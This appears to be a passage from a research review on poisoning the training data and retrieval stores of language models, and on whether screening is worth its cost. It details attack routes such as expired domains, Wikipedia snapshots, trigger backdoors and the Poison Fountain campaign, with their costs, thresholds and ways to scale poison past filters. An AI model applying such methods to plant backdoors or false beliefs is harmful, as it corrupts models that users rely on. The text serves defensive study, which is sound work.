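| A question repeated after a trigger | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | Content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting web text removes almost all of the strings that backdoors depend on, because a good paraphrase leaves out meaningless characters. About two thirds of the injected claims remain, because a paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning. Rewriting all web text would therefore protect well against the simplest triggers but rather little against false statements.

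### What the surviving text did to a model

To measure the effect of such text, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They took three pairs of rival brands from Zhang, Rando and colleagues' experiments: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first brand, 40 for poisoning and 20 for testing.

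The test compares two versions of an answer that differ only in which brand they praise. The score is how often the model gives the version that favours the planted brand a higher probability, so a model with no preference would score 50%. The largest clean model scored 52.5% after pre-training and 51.3% after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. The table shows how much higher the poisoned versions of that model scored:

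| Poison as a share of tokens | After pre-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

Instruction tuning removed most of the preference, although nothing in that stage was designed to do so. The remainder is hard to tell from chance, because clean models of different sizes also differed by a few points. When the poison was written as plain text, without labels such as "Q:" and "A:", the largest model's preference rose by 18.2 points in pre-training but was slightly below the clean model's after tuning.

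The preference faded more in larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest only 14%. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor was as strong after post-training as before. The kind of poison may explain the difference, since ordinary post-training data never contains the trigger but may well contain comparisons and recommendations. However, Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that biased comparisons survived post-training in models that had seen far less text than usual for their size. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

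This experiment also used much more poison than 250 comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poisoning rate amounts to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need nearly 8 million attempts to place that many. The highest rate would take a hundred times as many attempts. The researchers also mixed the poison directly into the training data, rather than leaving it at the bottom of long pages.

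These results come from small models and one open set of filters. Companies with larger models don't publish their filters, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that those companies' crawlers may also collect different pages. The 0.13% figure is best read as an estimate for Dolma 3 and similar datasets.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

An attacker who comments on random web pages can't know which pages will reach a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison a dataset that depend much less on luck.

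One way to inject data is to buy expired domains. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought an attacker control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Such collections can be vulnerable from the start. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, and some of its domains had expired by the day it was released, so an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images that day for less than $1,000.

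Carlini and colleagues bought a few of the domains listed in each of ten data sets, served no images from them, and logged who requested them. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. To measure the harm, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. An image classifier trained on that copy assigned one chosen picture the label they wanted in 60% of trials. This targeted attack required no control over the captions.

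The second route is Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which keep whatever was on each page when the site copied it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that a well-timed attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they expect Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

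Both routes have a partial remedy. A collection of links can include a hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the data sets added hashes, and a popular download tool added an option to check them. Three large collections published after the paper first appeared still lacked hashes when the researchers updated the paper.

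Checking hashes also has a high false positive rate, because website owners resize and re-encode their pictures for ordinary reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have thrown away the other 1.8 million, although the researchers found no sign of an attack on that collection.

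For Wikipedia, they recommended waiting before finalising a snapshot, so that volunteers have time to correct it. They estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%.

Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, because its pages change all the time for legitimate reasons and no trusted earlier version exists to compare them with. Most of the text also comes from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues put its share at 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3.

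In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set. Since then, propaganda has reached Common Crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network there in November 2024, and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects these articles to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The pages were available to developers, but the count doesn't show how many passed a filter or changed a model.

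### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning campaign that became public in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI crawlers to a stream of faulty text and code. According to Futurism, its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies.

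The best evidence on what happened to the material comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from Zhang, Rando and colleagues. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service and had three people review a sample of 322. The reviewers found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or code that does the opposite of what it should, in about 68% of the sample.

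They then ran the text through copies of three public sets of filters, along with ordinary pages from Common Crawl and genuine technical documentation, which the poison resembles:

| Filters | Poison Fountain text | Ordinary crawled pages | Genuine documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% | 55.3% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| DCLM | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The poison passed two of the three sets of filters more often than ordinary pages did, largely because it is in English and most of the crawl is not. Genuine documentation is a fairer comparison, and FineWeb's filters kept 13% of the poison but almost none of the documentation. Most of the poison they removed failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and manuals full of numbers and symbols fail that rule even more often.

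The filters for computer code were no better at finding errors. They kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the poisoned code samples that people had checked, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% were defective after. These filters are for files from shared code collections such as GitHub, so the result applies only if somebody uploads the poisoned code to one.

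Very little of the material seems to have reached the filters. Zhang and colleagues found 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl from January to June 2026, all from the developer's own site. They found no record of the one independent site they could check. The true number may be higher, since the service writes a new text for every request, so nobody can search for copies of a known one. AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect.

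Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this data, and no measurement shows that Poison Fountain has made a model worse. The finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model is a poor guide to Poison Fountain's effect, because those documents all paired the same trigger with the same response. Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next and have no trigger, so they compete with all the unpoisoned code and text in the training data. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, some kinds of faulty code did little harm even at high poison rates, while others did a lot.

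## When screening inputs is worth its cost

Operators screen data by checking it before a model learns from it or reads it, and rejecting, removing or flagging what looks harmful. This is a narrower purpose than that of the filters that prepare web text for training, which discard most of the text but barely distinguish malicious pages from legitimate ones. Screening can prevent damage that would be expensive to repair, but it also discards good data and takes work.

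### The case for stopping poison early

Poison that reaches a model can be hard to notice. Alber and colleagues' poisoned medical models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, and the largest of Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did slightly better than clean ones on ordinary tasks. If someone notices a wrong answer, its source may be a training document, a retrieved page or another user's rating. Repairs can also do damage, as Tian and Rizoiu's correction of false capitals did, and retraining without the poison costs about as much as the original training.

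*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that keeping text out of training works better than suppressing what a model has learned from it. The researchers wanted models that knew little about biological threats and were not studying poisoned data. They removed documents on related biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. For comparison, they trained a model on all the data and then applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted material.

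Further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid the circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked knowledge of those threats. They also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times what existing post-training safeguards withstood. This supports the case for screening only by analogy, because a planted falsehood may behave differently from genuine knowledge.

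O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier in their two-stage filter used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. At that rate, screening saves at least as much computation as it uses if it spares a developer one full retraining for every 120 models. A screen for poison could need much more computation, since poison has no fixed topic to search for. Reject On Negative Impact, the spam filter defence, made training take about 100 times as long.

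### Harm avoided and value lost

Suppose that a data set contains $p$ poisoned documents and $h$ honest ones. A screen catches a share $d$ of the poisoned documents and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the honest ones, which is its false positive rate. Screening is worth its cost if

$$L(p) - L\big((1-d)\,p\big) \;>\; f\,h\,v + c\,(p+h)$$

where $L(p)$ is the harm that $p$ poisoned documents do, $v$ is the value of one honest document and $c$ is the cost of checking one document. The left side is the harm avoided. The right side is the value of the good data lost plus the cost of checking everything.

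For example, take 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 are poisoned, and a screen that catches 95% of the poison and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest:

| | Before screening | Rejected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Good documents | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Poisoned documents are so rare that the screen discards about 105 good documents for every poisoned one, even though it sounds accurate. Assuming that checking is free and all poisoned documents are equally harmful, screening is worthwhile only if one poisoned document harms the model more than 105 good ones help it.

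A training set can usually meet that condition. Adding or removing one web page hardly changes a model, and the 989,901 good documents that remain contain most of the same information. The developer can often collect more documents.

A service that screens a million requests in the same way refuses 9,999 honest ones. The sender of each one loses the whole value of an answer, and the answers other people receive don't make up for it. Someone who sends 20 honest requests a day would get at least one wrong refusal on 18% of days. The false positive rate is the same as for web pages, but $v$ is close to zero for a web page and substantial for a request.

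A developer can lose fewer good documents by checking the rejected ones again. At two minutes each, a person could review all 10,094 in about 336 hours, compared with more than 33,000 hours for the whole set. Human review works only if the reviewer can recognise poison, which Barreno doubted most users could do with hostile spam. An automatic second check also makes errors. If it confirmed 95% of the poisoned documents and cleared 90% of the good ones, the developer would lose only about 1,000 good documents, but about 10 poisoned ones would get through instead of 5.

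### What five survivors can do

Five false documents on a subject that thousands of honest ones cover will probably have no noticeable effect. In other cases the remaining harm depends on how harm grows with the amount of poison. If it follows a power law with exponent $a$, like the ones Halder and colleagues fitted, removing 95% of the poison leaves about $0.05^a$ of the harm:

| Exponent $a$ | Harm left after removing 95% of the poison |
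|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% |

A backdoor may instead need some minimum number of documents. Souly and colleagues' gibberish trigger failed with 100 and worked with 250. Against that attack, screening the example data set would prevent no harm, because its 100 malicious documents are too few to create the backdoor. If the attacker had planted 250, the screen would leave 12 or 13 and prevent the backdoor.

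He could respond by planting 5,000, so that 250 survived. A screen that catches a fraction $d$ of malicious documents multiplies the number an attacker must submit by $1/(1-d)$, which is 20 when $d$ is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. That may not deter someone who can produce documents cheaply. Alber and colleagues generated 2,000 false medical articles for $5, so 20 times as many would cost about $100.

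An attack on a retrieval store can succeed even if only five of 100 poisoned documents pass the screen. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question they targeted. At that rate, 100 poisoned documents would cover 20 questions. If each document has a 5% chance of passing the screen, each question has a 23% chance of keeping at least one poisoned document in the store. On average, four or five of the 20 questions would still have one, and *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reported success with only one text per question.

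This calculation treats the survivors as a random sample. In practice they are more likely to have something in common that the screen doesn't detect, so all five could concern the same question.

False documents that get past screening don't always have the intended effect. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, rewrite biology texts in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with obvious errors. They mixed these texts into the last stage of training, hoping to make models trained on filtered data even more ignorant of biological threats. They found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering alone. They suspect that errors invented separately for each document don't add up to a coherent false belief. An attacker can avoid that problem by repeating one claim in every document.

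### What filtering costs a model

The filter O'Brien and colleagues built shows how much text a developer can discard without obvious damage. Its first stage searches each document for words on a list of biological terms. More than 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these words and go straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier screens the rest to determine which to remove.

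For the main part of training, the researchers used only the word list, which removed 8.42% of the documents. For the last part, which included more instructive and specialised text, the word list alone removed 9.36%. Adding the classifier as a more careful second check reduced this to 4.96%, keeping nearly half of the documents that the word list alone would have discarded.

The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests unrelated to biology, including 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. This is good evidence that a model can do without a twelfth of its training documents when they come mostly from one subject. But the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once, to match the unfiltered model's token count. So the result shows that other text can replace what the filter removed, not that training on fewer tokens would work as well. It also excludes biology,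 where an over-cautious filter would probably do the most damage.

Removing toxic text from training data can also make a model less capable. Longpre and colleagues, cited in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that models trained without toxic text were worse at recognising it and at answering questions in most of the subject areas tested. Li, Chen and colleagues then tested whether toxic text could even help a developer produce a politer model.

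They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then steered some of the models. Steering finds a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity, and shifts the activations the other way while the model writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' text on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts from a collection called ToxiGen:

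| Training data | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 28.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. Even weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering.

The researchers' explanation is that a model stores a rare concept less separately from others. They measure this with a quantity they call entanglement:

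$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the unit vector that represents concept $i$. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the direction of some other concept, which the operator may want to leave unchanged. In a tiny test model that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the researchers added examples of it.

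Strong steering still made the models worse at predicting text. Under strong steering, the prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 3.23 for the model trained on 4chan text and 2.88 for the clean one. With weak steering, the losses were nearly equal, at 2.65 and 2.63. The models with more toxic text also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion, which may have helped them on general tests. Steering helped most at 10% toxic text, but the researchers expect the best share to differ for other models.

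These findings are a good argument against removing text because it is unpleasant, but a poor one against screening for poison. An abusive post is an example of something a model needs to recognise, whereas a model learns nothing useful from random characters after a trigger. False claims fall between the two, because a model may learn to reject a common myth from pages that quote it and explain why it is wrong.

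### Refusing to answer and refusing to learn

A live screen checks requests while people wait for answers. If the model's weights are fixed and the system stores nothing, one user's text can't change what the next user receives, so screening it does nothing for later outputs. The operator may still have good reason to screen, because a request may be dangerous or a document the user pasted in may contain hidden instructions. But then the benefit to the current answer alone has to outweigh the harm of refusing honest requests.

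If the system will learn from the text or store it, the operator can also answer the request but keep the text out of the training data and the assistant's memory. Reject On Negative Impact, for example, excluded messages from training, but users still received them. A false positive then means losing one training example or one note instead of an answer, so the operator can use a much stricter screen.

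| What the screen decides | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to answer a request | One person gets no answer | One bad answer |
| Whether to save a note in memory | One person loses a useful note | Bad answers to that person until someone deletes the note |
| Whether to add a document to a retrieval store | Nobody can find a good document | Bad answers to anyone who asks about it until someone deletes it |
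| Whether to train on a document | One example fewer | Possibly bad answers to all users until a new model replaces this one |

The table assumes that only one person uses each memory. Even then, a single bad answer can do serious harm if it concerns a drug dose or if the model is an agent that runs commands.

Even when the training data has been screened, the model's later inputs still need checking. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, then gave their models each question with the abstract that contained the answer. The models trained on filtered data answered well, although they had never learned the material. A model trained on clean data can likewise repeat a false statement from a retrieved page.

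A detection rate alone doesn't show whether a screen is worth using, since a screen that refuses every request catches every attack. The operator also needs the false positive rate on its own traffic. If 100 of a million requests are malicious, a screen that catches 99% of them and refuses 0.1% of legitimate requests stops 99 attacks and about 1,000 legitimate requests. A screen that catches only 90% but refuses 0.01% of legitimate requests stops 90 attacks and about 100 legitimate requests. The second is better unless the nine extra attacks it lets through would do more harm than refusing about 900 more legitimate requests.

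### Attackers adapt

A screen's detection rate comes from tests on known attacks, but attackers can change their methods. Reject On Negative Impact caught every dictionary attack message but missed most of those aimed at a single email. The 95% in the example may therefore be too high for next year's attacks.

Screening can still be worthwhile at a much lower rate. Suppose each poisoned document does 1,000 times as much harm as a good document does good. The 100 poisoned documents then cancel the benefit of 100,000 good ones, while the screen discards 9,999 good ones. Ignoring the resources used for checking, screening is worthwhile if it catches more than 10% of the poisoned documents. If each poisoned document does only 150 times as much harm, the screen has to catch more than 67%, and a modest improvement in the attacks could make screening do more harm than good.

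Adapting to a screen can also weaken an attack. In the one-number model, a limit on how extreme an example can be forces the attacker to use milder poison, which does less harm per document. A screen can therefore reduce harm even if it catches nothing. Attackers also don't always succeed in adapting. The planted comments that Graf and colleagues revised did not do significantly better against web filters, although those filters were not designed to detect poison.

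The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other security agencies, advises that abrupt changes in a system's inputs or accuracy are more likely to indicate an attack, and gradual ones to indicate data drift, the natural change in data over time. That is a reasonable guide to what to investigate first, but gradual changes aren't necessarily safe, since harmless drift and steady poisoning can both lower accuracy slowly.

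### Whose text the screen rejects

A screen's false positive rate can be much higher for some groups than its average. Suppose 20,000 of the honest documents in the example are in a regional dialect. If the screen rejects 20% of those and 0.6% of the others, its overall false positive rate is still about 1%, but the model loses a fifth of its examples of the dialect. A live screen with the same error rates would refuse one in five requests from people who write in that dialect.

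O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias among the known problems of filtering web text and point out that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. A page that warns against a dangerous combination of drugs contains many of the same words as a page that recommends it.

A screen that can't tell pages spreading a false claim from pages correcting it can increase the share of false text. Suppose 300 pages spread the claim and 700 quote it to correct it. If a screen removes half of the false pages and 80% of the corrections, 150 false pages and 140 corrections remain, so the false share rises from 30% to 52%. Similarly, the FineWeb filters kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's faulty text than of genuine documentation.

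An operator can check for this problem by measuring false positives separately for each dialect, subject and kind of document, and by having people who know the dialect review a sample of what the screen rejects. Users of a live service also need a way to challenge a refusal. These steps make screening more work, and they require legitimate samples from each group, which may be scarce for the groups most at risk. An author whose page is left out of a training set can still publish on the web, but the model may serve people like that author less well.

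### False assurance

Operators may relax other precautions because they believe screened data is clean. Checking a small sample of the accepted documents can't justify that belief. If reviewers read $n$ random documents and find no poison, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the poison rate is below about $3/n$. Finding none in 3,000 documents from the example set would rule out rates above 0.1%, but the set could still contain about 990 poisoned documents. To rule out 250, reviewers would have to read nearly 12,000 documents and recognise every poisoned one they saw.

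Outsiders usually have even less information. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several developers of leading models had mentioned filtering harmful text out of their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. A company's statement that it screens its data is therefore weak evidence that its models haven't been poisoned.

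Developers should publish how often the screen misses malicious data and how often it wrongly rejects clean data for named kinds of attack, along with the total share of data rejected. They can estimate how much it misses by adding harmless test documents that imitate known attacks and counting how many it catches. The results don't show how well the screen would work against an unknown attack, so they don't justify dropping the other defences.

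### Defences that don't judge the text

Li, Zhao and colleagues divide defences against poisoning into those that remove suspicious data before training, those that limit its effect during training, and those that look for poisoned models or inputs afterwards. Most of these defences complement screening because they fail in different circumstances.

Source records show where each item came from and who has changed it. The NSA recommends keeping them in a signed, append-only record and using cryptographic hashes. These checks don't depend on recognising poison, so an attacker can't defeat them by writing more plausible text. But a document with a known origin can still be false, and a hash doesn't help if the file was already poisoned when the curator first approved it. Source records are probably most useful after an attack, because an operator who finds one poisoned document can look up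 everything else from the same source.

Robust training limits the harm from poisoned data that gets through. One method splits the data among many separate models and takes a vote. Suppose that 101 models each learn from a different share of the documents, and 70 of them answer a question correctly. An attacker has to change 20 votes to reverse the result. Each poisoned document affects only one model, so he needs at least 20 documents, and the five that got through in the example would not be enough. The drawback is that each model learns from less than 1% of the data. That might be acceptable for a simple classifier with plenty of examples, but it would badly weaken a large language model.

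The NSA also suggests adding enough good data to outnumber the poisoned examples. This helps against a false claim when the added data covers the same subject. It helps much less against a rare trigger, because the added data doesn't contain it.

Limiting what a system stores can be the easiest defence. If an assistant doesn't save notes from web pages, an attacker can't use a page to plant one. An operator can also let saved notes expire, keep each user's memory separate, and cap how many ratings one account contributes, as Bursztein advised for spam reports. These limits also hurt honest users, because the assistant forgets useful facts and learns less from the people who contribute most.

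Output checks, such as the medical knowledge-graph check, can catch the effects of poisoned data that every earlier defence missed, but the operator has to run them on every answer and accept their false positives.

O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking on models trained on filtered data. It made the models better at resisting several attacks and stopped them from using biothreat material supplied in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. No combination of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text. That attacker needs access to the weights, which people who post web pages or rate answers don't have.

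### What official texts ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires measures against data poisoning only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 15(5), on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their technical safeguards must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate the training data.

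The article requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks but doesn't specify a particular screen or detection rate, so providers can do the weighing described above. The list also covers response and repair, so a provider that only screened its data might not comply. Article 15(4) also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

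These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as some biometric systems.
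- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

If a system is already on the market when its compliance date arrives, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. High-risk systems that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 where the two sets of requirements overlap.

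The most detailed official advice on poisoned data is voluntary. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*.

NSA and its partners recommend screening at several points. They advise operators to check a data set before taking it in and not to store suspicious items. Operators should also look for statistical outliers and clean the data before every round of training or fine-tuning. New data and user feedback should meet the same security standards as the original training data. That rule would cover the ratings that Hillel and colleagues poisoned. The guidance also calls for monitoring a running system's inputs and outputs.

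Outlier detection can miss poisoned data that resembles honest data, as Steinhardt and colleagues' poisoned film reviews did. For text and images collected from the web, the guidance therefore suggests checking that sources agree, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. This would also reject accurate information that only one site has published, so it does the most harm on obscure subjects, where honest text is already scarce.

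The guidance gives no detection or false positive rates for any of these methods. It calls the filtering of training data for large models "a best-effort endeavor" and says it is impractical for now to prescribe exact methods. It asks suppliers of data and models to describe their filtering and provide test results where they can. It also says that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it until there is a better way to establish which sources to trust.
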